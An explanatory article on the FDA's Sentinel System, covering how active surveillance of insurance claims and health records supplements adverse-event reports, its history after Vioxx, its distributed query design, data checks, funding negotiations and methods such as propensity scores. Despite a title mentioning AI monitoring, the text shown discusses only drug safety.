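# The FDA's Sentinel System: searching health records for drug harms, and what it teaches about monitoring deployed AI

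## Why did the FDA stop relying on reports alone?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses the Sentinel System to check the safety of medicines already on sale. The system searches insurance bills and medical records for harms that follow a drug, while the records stay with the insurers and health systems that hold them. Congress ordered the FDA to build such a system in 2007, and the full version began operating in 2016. Until then, the agency relied mainly on passive reporting, which meant waiting for doctors, patients and manufacturers to report suspected harms. Sentinel does active surveillance, which means searching the records of a defined population whether or not anyone suspected a harm. The FDA still uses the reports and receives millions of them a year, but it added the record searches because neither the trials before approval nor the reports afterwards could show how often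 a drug harms people.

### What trials leave unknown

Before a company can sell a new drug, it tests the drug in clinical trials, often on a few thousand people. Trials of that size catch common side effects but can miss rare ones. Suppose 3,000 people take the drug and none of them suffers liver failure. If each patient's true risk is p, the chance that all n patients escape it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest risk compatible with that result, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the p that makes this chance 5%. Since ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p for small p, the highest compatible risk is roughly 3/n, or 1 in 1,000 for these 3,000 patients.

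If a trial records no cases of a harm, the upper 95% confidence limit on its risk is about 3 divided by the number of patients, which statisticians call the rule of three. The methods paper *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives the rule for samples above 30 and warns that zero events do not show that a drug is free of the harm. If none of 3,000 trial patients develops liver failure, the risk could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. At that rate, two million people taking the drug would have 2,000 cases. By the same rule, a trial needs about 30,000 patients to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a harm that affects 1 in 10,000.

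The rule covers only events that never occur in the trial. Heart attacks occur with or without the drug, so researchers must determine whether the treated group has more of them than expected, and chance variation can easily obscure a modest excess. Trials also often end before a slow harm has had time to appear, and they leave people out. U.S. Congress' *H. R. 3580*, the 2007 bill that created Sentinel's mandate, lists older people, people with several illnesses, pregnant women and children as examples of groups that approval trials may omit or underrepresent.

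### How a report reaches the FDA

*Challenges for the FDA* (2007) describes several routes by which the FDA receives reports of suspected harm once a drug is on sale. It summarises a workshop held by the Institute of Medicine, a non-governmental body that advised the US government on health. Doctors, other health workers and consumers can report voluntarily through a programme called MedWatch. Manufacturers must pass on the reports they receive at regular intervals, and within 7 or 15 days when an event is both serious and unexpected.

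FDA staff then search the database for signals. A signal is information suggesting that a drug may cause a harm that nobody has yet confirmed or ruled out. The agency publishes new signals every quarter, and the FDA's *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks* states that a drug's appearance on the list means only that the agency is evaluating the signal. The evaluation may end with no action, a label change, restrictions on use, more data-gathering or removal from the market.

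The reporting system is useful for some harms. It covers every drug and the whole country, and even a handful of reports can suggest that a drug is responsible when few people get the illness for other reasons. The standard examples are acute liver failure and aplastic anaemia, a failure of the bone marrow. But the system is poorly suited to measuring how often a harm happens.

### Why reports yield no rates

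A rate is the number of events divided by the number of people at risk, and reports supply neither number. They miss most events. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* cites a 2006 estimate that only 5–10% of drug reactions reach a reporting system, but adds that the true extent of under-reporting is unknown and may differ between drugs and between serious and minor reactions.

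That variation matters more than the low average. If doctors always reported one case in ten, the FDA could multiply the reports by ten. But reporting rates vary too much for a single correction factor to work, even for dramatic illnesses. The hospital review *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin detaches. Canada had 674 episodes over six years, and the national monitoring programme received reports of 4% of them. Staff at one Australian centre had filed reports for 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions to drugs.

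The fraction also changes with news coverage. In New Zealand, reports about the antidepressant venlafaxine averaged 6 a month before the media covered a switch to a generic version. During four months of television coverage they averaged about 79 a month, according to *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding*. (A nocebo response is a symptom that people develop because they expect it.) A larger surge followed in France in 2017, when a new formula of the thyroid drug Levothyrox went on sale amid heavy coverage. The manufacturer had changed only the inactive ingredients. Patients reported about 32,000 adverse effects in France that year, 42% of the annual total for all drugs, and *Monitoring Adverse Drug Events in Web Forums* notes that investigators found no pharmacological reason for the surge. Many of those patients may well have felt ill, but the number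 of reports can't show whether a drug has become more harmful or the public more worried.

Reports also lack a count of the people who took the drug without trouble, and a comparison group to show how many would have fallen ill anyway. One example from the Institute of Medicine workshop was Menactra, a meningitis vaccine approved in 2005. In the 15 months after approval, the authorities received 15 reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, an inflammation of the nerves, soon after vaccination. Manufacturers had distributed an estimated 5.7 million doses. About 1.5 people per 100,000 develop the syndrome each year without any vaccine. If "soon after" means within six weeks, and if every dose was given, those doses account for about 660,000 person-years of observation, in which about ten cases would occur by coincidence.

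Fifteen reported cases against an expected ten is weak evidence of harm if doctors reported every case, since chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 8% of the time. If doctors reported only half, there were really 30 cases and the vaccine looks dangerous, but no one can tell from the 15 reports alone which is true.

Researchers can partly work around the missing count of users with a disproportionality analysis, which checks whether an illness makes up a larger share of the reports for one drug than of the reports for other drugs. If liver failure accounted for 5% of one drug's reports and 1% of the reports for all other drugs, the possible link would be worth investigating. But the analysis still relies on reports, so it has the same biases, and duplicate reports can inflate the result.

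### The reporting system since March 2026

On 11 March 2026 the FDA replaced its main drug database, the Adverse Event Reporting System (later FAERS), with the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS). The FDA said it had been processing about 6 million reports a year across seven databases, which cost about $37 million a year to run. AEMS publishes reports in real time instead of quarterly, and the agency planned for it to cover all FDA-regulated products by the end of May. *Early Evaluation of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Adverse Event Monitoring* found 32.8 million reports on drugs and biological products in the public dashboard on launch day, about half of them from consumers.

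AEMS still shows only how many reports a drug has drawn, not how many people use it, so readers can't work out a rate or compare two products, as a critique in The Scientist points out. The critique also faults the FDA for launching AEMS without a formal comment period and for leaving users to find the caveats themselves. It notes that during the COVID-19 pandemic, campaigners cited raw death counts from the vaccine database as proof that vaccines were killing thousands.

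The complaint about caveats seems somewhat overstated. According to the Association of Immunization Managers' *The FDA's New Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) Database*, visitors must first acknowledge a pop-up notice that the data alone cannot establish event rates or compare them between products. The complaint about the denominator stands, and the FDA acknowledges on its AEMS page that reports cannot be used to estimate how often events occur. Faster publication also doesn't fix underreporting. The week AEMS launched, PharmTech (2026) described an FDA complaint about the ingredient in Ozempic and Wegovy that cited three unreported deaths.

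The missing figures on drug use exist in the United States, but they are scattered among insurers, pharmacy benefit managers (the firms that run drug coverage for insurers) and health systems, according to the critique in The Scientist. Twenty years ago, after the failure of a painkiller, reformers wanted the FDA to search these kinds of records.

### Vioxx

Merck began selling the painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) in 1999. It was one of a new class of drugs, the COX-2 inhibitors, which were meant to relieve arthritis with less damage to the stomach. The data behind its approval covered about 5,000 patients, according to the FDA's *Vioxx (rofecoxib) Questions and Answers*.

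Within a year, a randomised trial called VIGOR found that arthritis patients on Vioxx had more heart attacks and other cardiovascular events than patients on an older painkiller, naproxen. According to NEJM Clinician, Merck's researchers attributed the difference to naproxen, which they thought protected the heart. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether Vioxx was harming the heart or naproxen was protecting it. The FDA added the findings to Vioxx's label in April 2002, and the drug stayed on sale.

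APPROVe, a trial testing whether Vioxx prevented colon polyps from returning, settled the matter. It ended early because patients taking Vioxx had more heart attacks and strokes than those taking a placebo. The difference first appeared after 18 months of continuous treatment. Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004. By then doctors had written more than 100 million prescriptions, and about two million people worldwide were taking it, according to KFF Health News' *Merck Withdraws Arthritis Drug Vioxx From Market Over Safety Concerns*.

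Reports were a poor tool for detecting a harm like this one. Many people with arthritis are at an age when heart attacks are common, so a doctor who treats one of them for a heart attack has little reason to suspect the painkiller and report it to the FDA. Even a large number of reports would not have shown whether Vioxx users were having more heart attacks than similar people on other drugs.

### From Vioxx to the 2007 mandate

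On 22 September 2006 the Institute of Medicine published *The Future of Drug Safety*. *Institute of Medicine report urges major changes at Food and Drug Administration* (Landers, 2006) says the report aimed to restore confidence in the monitoring of prescription drugs. The Institute concluded that surveillance after approval was neither comprehensive nor systematic enough to detect and interpret signals efficiently. It wanted the FDA to review its reporting database and screen it routinely with statistical methods. It also wanted the agency to study data from large automated healthcare databases, estimate background rates of illness, and hire epidemiologists to do this work.

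At the time of the workshop that followed in 2007, the FDA was still far from having such a system. It had contracts with health plans, state insurance programmes and the veterans' health service that covered about 26 million people, but it used them for one drug question at a time, and the databases were not linked. The FDA had no funding to upgrade its reporting database. According to the Institute of Medicine, it also had neither the money nor a plan for the larger infrastructure.

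Two of the speakers, Richard Platt and Mark McClellan, a former FDA commissioner, argued for a system with data on 100 million people. They thought it would have detected the heart risk of Vioxx within a few months. Platt used the Menactra case to argue that the system needed to be large. The federal government already ran an active system for vaccines, the Vaccine Safety Datalink, but it held data on only about 100,000 of the 5.7 million doses. By the same six-week calculation as before, about 0.2 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome would be expected after those doses by coincidence. Even if the vaccine had doubled the risk, the Datalink would most likely have contained no cases.

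The speakers were fairly confident the technology was within reach. i3 Drug Safety had a prototype that searched the records of 12 million insured people and returned answers in a minute or two, and GlaxoSmithKline had tested one on about 45 million. They were less sure what to look for. At an FDA meeting in March 2007, experts had named three uses: checking a particular drug for a harm that trials or pharmacology suggested, monitoring all drugs for a short list of serious events, and finding harms that nobody expected. Platt wanted the first funding to go toward checking for expected harms, because the science of finding unexpected ones was much less developed.

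Congress acted that autumn. The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act, whose date the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Amendments Act of 2007 (P.L. 110-85)* (2010) gives as 27 September 2007, told the FDA in section 905 to build an active system for identifying risks after approval. The agency had two years to develop the methods, working with public, academic and private bodies, and one further year to put procedures in place. The U.S. Congress also wrote in two goals for size:

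| Date | Patients whose data the system should include |
| --- | --- |
| 1 July 2010 | at least 25 million |
| 1 July 2012 | at least 100 million |

The first goal was slightly below what the FDA's separate contracts already covered in 2007, so the early work was more about linking databases than finding patients. The sources named in the Act were federal data, such as those of Medicare (the public insurance programme for older people), and private data, such as insurance claims and pharmacy purchases. The Act barred the system from disclosing information that identifies patients. Congress also kept the reports and required regular screening of them. Section 901 of *110th Congress Public Law 85* bars the FDA from ordering a company to do a safety study unless the agency first finds that the reports and the new system together will not be sufficient.

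### What records add, and the problem they bring

Claims data, the main source, are the bills that doctors, hospitals and pharmacies send to insurers. Each bill records diagnoses, procedures or dispensed drugs as codes with dates. A hospital bills for treating a heart attack whatever caused it, so the record exists even if nobody suspects a drug. An electronic health record (EHR) is the clinical file that a hospital or practice keeps, with test results, measurements and the doctor's free-text notes. It contains more detail about the patient's condition than a bill does.

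Records of this kind correct many of the defects of reports. They show who received a drug, which supplies the denominator, and who later had a coded diagnosis, which supplies a numerator that does not depend on a doctor's suspicions or television publicity. They also include people who took a different drug or none, so researchers can compare the groups.

The comparison can mislead because doctors do not prescribe drugs at random. People who take a drug may already differ in risk from the comparison group, and the resulting distortion is called confounding. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* (Hammad, Davis and Afsar, 2024) gives an example from Vioxx's class, the COX-2 inhibitors. Doctors tend to prescribe these drugs to patients who are prone to stomach bleeding, since the drugs are meant to be gentler on the stomach. Those patients bleed more often,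 so the drug can look like the cause.

To see how large the effect can be, suppose that 4% of patients with a history of ulcers bleed in a year and 1% of other patients do, whichever painkiller they take. If ulcer patients make up 80% of those on the new drug and 20% of those on the old one, 3.4% of patients on the new drug will bleed, compared with 1.6% on the old one. The new drug appears to double the risk, even though the two drugs are equally safe for any given patient. Studying more patients, even a hundred million, would make the estimate more precise without correcting this error.

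The FDA therefore had to develop methods as well as connect databases, and it began with a small pilot called Mini-Sentinel in 2009. A coordinating centre at Harvard Pilgrim Health Care worked with insurers and health systems that kept their own data. The full Sentinel System followed in 2016. The National Law Review's *FDA Expands Big Data Use with Sentinel System* reports 18 partner institutions, including the insurer Aetna, the hospital company HCA, Kaiser Permanente and Duke University.

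## How does a query run through Sentinel?

FDA staff write down a question, and a contractor, the Sentinel Operations Center, turns it into a computer program. The Harvard Pilgrim Health Care Institute leads the center. Each organisation that holds patient records, known as a data partner, runs the program on its own machines and sends back the results, mostly as totals. FDA staff do not open the insurers' files. The Sentinel Initiative, the FDA programme that includes the system, lists 13 data partners, including the insurers Aetna and Humana, five regional arms of Kaiser Permanente, and Duke and Vanderbilt universities, which hold data from Medicare and from Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes.

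### From a question to a program

In the earlier example, doctors give the new painkiller mostly to patients with a history of ulcers. Suppose the FDA wants to know whether people who start it go to hospital with stomach bleeding more often than people who start an older painkiller. The agency's epidemiologists first settle the study design with the Operations Center: whom to include, what counts as a bleed and how long to follow each patient.

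The Center rarely needs to write a new program. It maintains a standard package, the Query Request Package, written in the statistical language SAS, and staff set the package's parameters to fit the design. For the painkiller study they might enter:

- the product codes of both painkillers, and a study period from January 2021 to June 2023;
- at least 183 days of insurance before the first dispensing, with no dispensing of either drug in that time, so that everyone in the study is a new user;
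- a permitted gap of 14 days between one supply and the next, after which the program treats the patient as having stopped;
- a hospital stay with a diagnosis code for gastrointestinal bleeding, as the outcome.

Most questions are simpler than this one. The Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System (2022 to 2024)* (2025) counts just over 100 analyses in those three years that only described, for example, how many people took a drug or how often an illness occurred, and another 45 that compared groups of patients. When injectable methotrexate, a cancer drug, ran short in March 2023, the FDA used Sentinel to check whether children with cancer were still receiving it, and found little change.

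Partners can produce some counts from ready-made tables instead of running a full study. The tables cover diagnoses, procedures and drug use, according to *Sentinel Summary Tables*, part of the documentation for PopMedNet, a software platform that sends queries to separate databases. Each partner keeps its own set behind its firewall.

### What the program reads

The same program can run at every site because every partner has converted its data into the Sentinel Common Data Model, a fixed set of tables with fixed columns. The partners convert the data themselves and remove or mask names and other direct identifiers as they do so. The rows below show simplified data for an invented woman, patient 004417.

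| Table | Date | What the row records |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Enrolment | 1 January 2021 to 30 September 2022 | Medical cover: yes. Drug cover: yes |
| Diagnosis | 20 May 2021 | Clinic visit, code K25.9 (stomach ulcer without bleeding) |
| Dispensing | 14 September 2021 | New painkiller, 30 days' supply |
| Dispensing | 14 October 2021 | New painkiller, 30 days' supply |
| Dispensing | 15 November 2021 | New painkiller, 30 days' supply |
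| Diagnosis | 29 November 2021 | Hospital stay, code K92.2 (gastrointestinal bleeding) |

The program finds the first dispensing, on 14 September, and looks back 183 days to 15 March. The woman had both kinds of cover throughout that period and received neither painkiller, so she enters the study as a new user. The program also records her ulcer in May, which falls within the same period, as a risk factor. It then joins her supplies into one period of use. The first two last until 12 November and the third begins on 15 November, leaving two days uncovered, well within the permitted gap. The bleed on 29 November therefore counts as occurring on the drug, 76 days after she started it.

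The other five rows are hard to interpret without the enrolment row. If the woman had left her insurer on 30 October, the insurer would have no record of the November bleed. A program that used only diagnoses would count her as a patient who took the drug and did not bleed. With the enrolment dates, the program stops counting her days on 30 October and treats what happened later as unknown.

The model keeps the medical codes from each partner's own systems because translating them into a single vocabulary can lose detail. The FDA has added tables as its questions changed. In 2016 it added drugs given in hospital, in 2018 links between mothers and infants, and in 2023 facts that software extracts from doctors' notes.

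### Pooling the results

After running the program, a partner sends de-identified results to the Operations Center. In the painkiller study, patient 004417 would add one bleed and 0.21 person-years (76 days) to her insurer's totals for the new drug. Some queries return more detail than totals. Between 2022 and 2024, 11 analyses used a module that lists individual patients' histories line by line.

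The Operations Center then has to combine the partners' figures, and simple addition can give the wrong answer because the partners insure different kinds of people. Suppose one partner has mostly older members and the other mostly younger ones:

| Data partner | New drug: bleeds / person-years | Old drug: bleeds / person-years | Bleeds per 1,000 person-years, new and old |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
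| Mostly older members | 80 / 8,000 | 20 / 2,000 | 10 and 10 |
| Mostly younger members | 4 / 2,000 | 16 / 8,000 | 2 and 2 |
| Simple total | 84 / 10,000 | 36 / 10,000 | 8.4 and 3.6 |

Neither partner's data show any difference between the drugs, yet the totals suggest that the new one more than doubles the risk. This is confounding again, this time by age. A standard remedy, the Mantel–Haenszel method, compares the drugs within each partner before combining. Write a and b for a partner's bleeds on the new and old drugs, A and B for the person-years on each, and T for A + B. The pooled rate ratio is then

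Σ(a × B / T) ÷ Σ(b × A / T).

For these two partners it is (16 + 3.2) ÷ (16 + 3.2), or 1. The Center needs only four numbers from each partner for this calculation, so it can do it without seeing any patient's record, as long as it keeps the partners' results separate until the last step.

The Center delivers a final report to the FDA, which reviews it and decides what to do. Between 2022 and 2024, the Sentinel website also published 221 analyses from 93 studies, and the Operations Center posted the program code for 39 of its analysis packages.

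### Why the records stay with the partners

The privacy assessment by HHS, the FDA's parent department, gives several reasons for using a distributed design instead of one central database. The design reduces the need to share identifiable patient information, and the partners keep physical and operational control of their data. Each partner also knows the quirks of its own system. For instance, an insurer might know that it changed its pharmacy contractor in a certain month, which would explain a sudden dip in dispensings that looked alarming to outsiders.

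Keeping the data close to their source also helps in checking billing codes, which are sometimes wrong. The surest check is to read the patient's chart. When the FDA awarded its current contract in 2019, it listed the ability to trace clinical information back to the medical record among the features it wanted to keep.

The design has drawbacks. If a pooled result looks strange, FDA staff can't look through the rows to find out why, so they have to ask the partner or send another program. Nobody can routinely link the records of a person who moves from one partner to another, so that person's history ends at the first and starts over at the second. Every partner must also convert its data correctly, since one partner's mistake can distort a pooled result.

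FDA's *Update on Facilitation of Public and Sponsor Access* explains that the agency has no direct access to the partners' data and so cannot give outsiders access. A drug company, university or non-profit organisation can put a question to part of the network through IMEDS, a separate programme run by the Reagan-Udall Foundation. The Sentinel Initiative has no mechanism for research collaborations proposed by independent investigators. Anyone can download the programs and run them on other data in the same format. This helps check the methods, but it tests a particular finding less well than rerunning the study on the original records.

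### Checking the data

Partners refresh their data regularly, and each refresh must pass a review before the FDA can use it. According to Sentinel Initiative's *How Sentinel Works*, the Operations Center supplies a quality-checking program that tests more than 900 parameters at three levels. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Level | What it tests | Who does it | A fault it might catch |
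| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Whether the data are complete and valid | The program | A dispensing row with no date |
| 2 | Whether the tables agree with one another | The program | A hospital diagnosis for a patient who appears in no other table |
| 3 | Whether the data are consistent with the previous refresh | Operations Center staff | A third of all dispensings missing since last time |

The partner runs the program on its own data until the data pass the first two levels. It then sends the output to the Operations Center, with an explanation of anything odd. Center staff carry out the third review, send back questions, and approve the data once the partner has answered.

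The third level needs human judgement because a sudden change in the data can be real. The steep fall in clinic visits in spring 2020 would look like a data error, but Americans did see doctors less often. A Sentinel project found that the pandemic affected health care use most between March and July of that year.

These checks catch errors in how partners store and convert data, but they are much less likely to catch a mistake made in the clinic. If a doctor's office bills for a stomach bleed that was really something else, the row is complete and consistent, so it passes all three levels.

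### How many people are in it?

The usual figures for Sentinel's size come from April 2024: 1.3 billion person-years of data, 371 million patient identifiers and 128.7 million people still adding new records. Sentinel Initiative's *Key Database Statistics* (2024) shows that the 371 million is itself a subset. The database then held 500.1 million identifiers, of which 371.5 million had at least one day of both medical and drug cover. Most drug studies need both. The Sentinel Initiative (2025) updated the figures in October 2025:

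| | April 2024 | October 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All patient identifiers | 500.1 million | 541.5 million |
| Identifiers with medical and drug cover | 371.5 million | 405.0 million |
| Of these, still adding new data | 128.7 million | 138.7 million |
| Person-years | 1.3 billion | 1.5 billion |
| Medical encounters | 24.0 billion | 27.7 billion |
| With at least one laboratory result | 73.2 million | 83.3 million |
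| Deliveries with a link between mother and infant | 11.8 million | 13.5 million |

The United States has roughly 340 million inhabitants, so the 541.5 million identifiers can't each belong to a different living American. The records go back to 2000, and many of the people in them have since died. Others appear more than once. A woman who had Aetna insurance through one job, Humana through the next and Medicare after retiring could have three identifiers and be counted as three patients.

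The 138.7 million figure is a better measure of how many people Sentinel can currently monitor. It is well above the 100 million that Congress asked for, but only about a third of the 405 million identifiers. The 1.5 billion person-years of data average 3.7 years per identifier, sometimes split across more than one period. That is ample for studying a bleed that happens within weeks, but far fewer patients have records long enough to study a cancer that takes ten years to develop.

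Some of the growth came from adding new kinds of data. The number of deliveries with linked mother and infant records more than doubled between 2022 and 2024, largely because the FDA brought in national data from Medicaid, which pays for about 42% of US births. Partners match mothers to infants mainly by the family's insurance number, and they discard a possible match if the infant has no identifier of its own within a year. The FDA also linked Medicare, Medicaid and part of two national insurers' data to the National Death Index, which raised the number of recorded deaths from 36.9 million to 41.3 million.

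### The network that links bills to medical records

Insurance claims omit many clinical details, such as whether a patient smokes. To fill some of these gaps, the Sentinel Innovation Center, which the FDA set up in 2019, built a second, much smaller network that links patients' electronic health records to their claims. This network, called the Real-World Evidence Data Enterprise, uses the same common data model and has a commercial part and an academic part.

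The commercial part covers more than 21 million people and comes from two data companies. HealthVerity supplies mostly records of clinic visits, and TriNetX supplies records from 20 healthcare organisations with an emphasis on hospitals. Both link the records to claims from more than 150 insurers and other payers. The academic part covers 4.5 million people at four institutions: Mass General Brigham, Duke, Vanderbilt and Kaiser Permanente Washington. Each links its records to claims from a different source, so Duke, for example, uses Medicare claims and Kaiser Permanente Washington uses its own.

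The rules on access are looser than in the main network. The Innovation Center chose its partners partly because they could share raw data with it under data use agreements. Researchers can therefore examine the source data themselves instead of sending a program and waiting for totals, as they would in the main network. The commercial companies provide doctors' free-text notes for only some of their patients. Staff researchers at the academic sites can read the notes with few restrictions. *The FDA Sentinel Real World Evidence Data Enterprise (RWE-DE)* describes a standard way to store those notes so that researchers can retrieve them when needed for a study.

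The two parts can work together. The FDA judged that the main system could not identify acute pancreatitis well enough. For a later study of the illness in people taking a class of diabetes drugs, the Innovation Center used a method of identifying it that researchers had developed and tested on records at Kaiser Permanente Washington. The center applied the method to the larger commercial data.

Even so, the linked network can't replace the main one. It covers about 25 million people, fewer than a fifth of the number now adding data to the main database, and the HealthVerity claims span only 2018 and 2019. It would probably contain too few cases of a rare harm from a rarely used drug.

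The FDA has other sources of medical records for particular needs. HCA Healthcare, which runs 182 hospitals and provides about 6% of US inpatient care, supplies data on request. During the pandemic, the agency began using a TriNetX platform with about 150 million patient records. The contributing organisations refresh most of these records at least every four weeks.

### Who runs and pays for Sentinel?

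The FDA sets Sentinel's priorities, commissions the studies and reviews the results, while contractors do most of the technical work. The third five-year contract dates from 2019, and by December 2025 the system was running on an extension. The FDA had delayed the next round of contracting to review its experience, according to Citeline's *US FDA's Sentinel System Strives To Stay Ahead Of Its Own Success*. The contractors also run fewer centres now. An outreach centre finished its work and closed, and the Innovation Center's projects moved to the Operations Center in October 2024.

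Sentinel's money comes partly from the FDA's ordinary budget and partly from fees that drug companies pay under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA). Congress renews the Act every five years, after the FDA and the industry negotiate what the agency will do with the fees. The current version expires in September 2027.

The FDA wants to use the next version to support a reorganisation it calls Sentinel 3.0. In a notice to prospective contractors, the FDA (2024) described four components:

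- a coordinating centre inside the FDA;
- a "data hub" contract to supply health data and scientific support;
- a second contract for managing the programme;
- federal partners such as the agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid.

The largest change is that FDA staff would run the analyses instead of contractors. The agency proposed to pay for ten full-time posts out of Sentinel's existing operating funds, according to minutes of a 4 December 2025 meeting in FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Reauthorization* (2025).

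It is less clear how much of the present network would survive. At a meeting on 10 December, the FDA told industry that the lessons from the linked network would remain valuable even if Sentinel 3.0 had a different architecture. A data hub contract could leave records where they are, or it could give FDA analysts access to more of them.

### What the drug companies asked for

At the December meetings, the FDA supported its request for continued funding with a list of results, including 784 analyses completed since 2016. It asked to keep yearly operating funds at their existing level but did not seek to renew two special allocations, $14 million for pregnancy safety and $2.25 million for a statistical project, because that work was due to finish. Negotiators from the industry's two main trade associations, PhRMA and BIO, said they valued Sentinel but had questions about access and cost.

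The negotiators wanted to know what access companies would have to data in Sentinel 3.0, and they later proposed wider access to data and analyses, along with quarterly meetings. They also asked why the FDA so often finds that Sentinel's main database and standard tools, together called ARIA (Active Risk Identification and Analysis), cannot answer a safety question. Under the 2007 Act, a finding that ARIA is sufficient can spare a company the expense of a study, and the negotiators said they expected such findings to become more common as the system matured. The FDA replied that most of the failures came from the limits of claims data and gaps in methods.

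The companies asked for Sentinel's total spending in each year from 2018 to 2025, divided between user fees and the FDA's own budget. They held that the fees were meant to add to the public money, not replace it. This seems a reasonable request from a funder, and the minutes do not show a full answer. The FDA said those figures reflected historical costs and pointed to a forthcoming request for proposals, which would give the maximum value of the new contracts. It declined to provide figures by project. On 17 December the FDA listed its Sentinel staff by type of job and shared the current contract's published ceiling, warning that ceilings can rise, as this one had during the pandemic. It also told the negotiators that parts of their proposal were not feasible.

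In January 2026, the two sides moved towards simpler wording and discussed regular meetings on Sentinel. The FDA's minutes of 21 January record interest in letting companies submit short outlines of planned observational studies, so that the agency could identify unacceptable ones early. FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Reauthorization* (2026) notes that when the agency presented the proposed agreement to consumer groups on 20 April, some raised the concern that independent researchers need the data too. The technical negotiations were over by mid-May, according to American Action Forum's *PDUFA VIII* (2026).

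The FDA announced the proposed agreement on 14 August 2026. It would cover fiscal years 2028 to 2032 and commit the agency to supporting Sentinel 3.0 through continued investment in data infrastructure, processes, tools and training for reviewers, according to *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026), a summary by the law firm Arnold & Porter. The summary does not mention wider access for companies or quarterly meetings on Sentinel. The public can comment until 16 October 2026, and Congress must pass new legislation for the FDA to keep collecting the fees after September 2027.

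## How does Sentinel tell a drug's effect from coincidence?

Suppose the pooled results of the invented painkiller study show more bleeds among people who started the new drug. The drug may have caused the extra bleeds. But they could also be due to chance, the new drug's patients may already have been more likely to bleed, or some of the recorded bleeds may never have happened. A confidence interval deals with chance. Ruling out the other explanations takes a careful study design, reliable diagnoses and a way to check for what the records leave out.

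Sentinel's standard tools offer two designs for testing a suspected harm. A cohort study compares people who start the drug with people who start an alternative. A self-controlled study compares the days just after treatment with other days in the same person's life. Searching for unsuspected harms takes different software.

### Comparing new users of two drugs

A cohort study begins at the first dispensing because people who have taken a drug for a long time are a selected group. If 10,000 people start a painkiller and 300 of them stop within a month because of stomach bleeding, a study that enrols whoever is taking it a year later will miss those 300, and the drug will look safer than it is. Starting at the first dispensing also lets researchers adjust for patients' health as it was before the drug could affect it. If the drug raises blood pressure and researchers adjust for blood pressure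 measured a year later, they remove part of the drug's harm from their estimate.

Researchers prefer to compare a drug with an active comparator, which is another drug for the same condition, rather than with no treatment. People who take no painkiller tend to differ from those who do in ways that are hard to measure. *Target Trial Emulation in Observational Research* points to health-seeking behaviour. Someone who rarely sees a doctor has fewer prescriptions and also fewer recorded diagnoses. Non-users also have no first dispensing, so there is no natural day on which to start counting. *Core Concepts in Pharmacoepidemiology* adds that patients must be new to both drugs, which is why the painkiller study excluded anyone who had received either one in the previous 183 days.

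For example, Sentinel compared new users of dabigatran, a drug that prevents blood clots, with new users of warfarin, an older drug, among patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat (Connolly, Maro and colleagues, 2016, *Developments, Applications, and Methodological Challenges to the Use of Propensity Score Matching*). The study left out people with recent clots, joint replacements, dialysis or diseased heart valves, so the remaining patients were more likely to be taking either drug for the same reason.

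An active comparator narrows the question to how one drug's risk compares with another's. If both painkillers double the risk of bleeding compared with taking nothing, the study will find no difference between them. If one does better than the other, the study can't show whether the better drug protects patients or the worse one harms them. Merck's researchers faced the same ambiguity when their trial compared Vioxx with naproxen.

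Each patient's follow-up in the painkiller study ends as soon as one of these things happens:

- the patient bleeds;
- the supply runs out and the permitted gap passes without a refill;
- the patient switches to the other painkiller;
- the patient dies or leaves the insurer;
- the study period ends.

The study stops counting bleeds when treatment stops, because otherwise a bleed two years later would count against a drug that had already left the body. But some patients give up a painkiller because their stomach hurts and then bleed a few weeks later, and the study misses those bleeds. Researchers can check for this by rerunning the analysis and following patients whether or not they stay on the drug, as most trials do.

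Researchers must also start counting follow-up time at the same point for everyone. Suppose they define a user as someone with three monthly dispensings but count the days from the first one. Anyone who dies before the third isn't counted as a user, so the drug appears to keep users alive for the first two months. Epidemiologists call this period immortal time. Sentinel's tool avoids the problem by classifying patients according to the drug they start and counting from that point.

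The program summarises the comparison as a hazard ratio, which is the rate of bleeding on the new drug divided by the rate on the old one among people still being followed. A ratio of 1 means the rates are the same, and 2 means the rate on the new drug is twice as high.

### The propensity score

People who start two similar drugs can still differ. In the earlier example, most patients with a past ulcer received the new painkiller, although the two drugs were equally safe. With 10,000 patients on each drug, the numbers are:

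| | New drug: patients | New drug: bleeds | Old drug: patients | Old drug: bleeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Past ulcer | 8,000 | 320 | 2,000 | 80 |
| No past ulcer | 2,000 | 20 | 8,000 | 80 |
| Total | 10,000 | 340 | 10,000 | 160 |

The propensity score is the probability that a patient with recorded characteristics x receives the study drug instead of its comparator:

e(x) = P(drug | x).

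Of the 10,000 patients with a past ulcer, 8,000 received the new drug, so their score is 0.8. For the others it is 0.2. The score is useful because patients who share one are comparable on everything that went into it. By Bayes' rule, among patients with score e,

Suppose e is the probability that a patient with recorded characteristics x takes the drug. Among patients with the same e, Bayes' rule gives P(x | drug, e) = P(drug | x) × P(x | e) ÷ P(drug | e) = e × P(x | e) ÷ e = P(x | e). So at any given e, patients who took the drug and patients who didn't have, on average, the same mix of recorded characteristics.

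Among patients with the same score, which drug a patient took is unrelated to their recorded characteristics, as if a weighted coin toss had decided the treatment.

Mini-Sentinel's *Statistical Methods for Estimating Causal Risk Differences* covers matching, stratification and weighting as ways to use the score. Matching pairs each patient on the new drug with one on the old drug who has nearly the same score. Here the patients form 2,000 pairs with a score of 0.8 and 2,000 with a score of 0.2. The 4,000 matched patients on each drug have 80 + 20 = 100 bleeds, so the risk ratio falls from 2.1 to 1. However, matching excludes 12,000 of the 20,000 patients because they have no partner.

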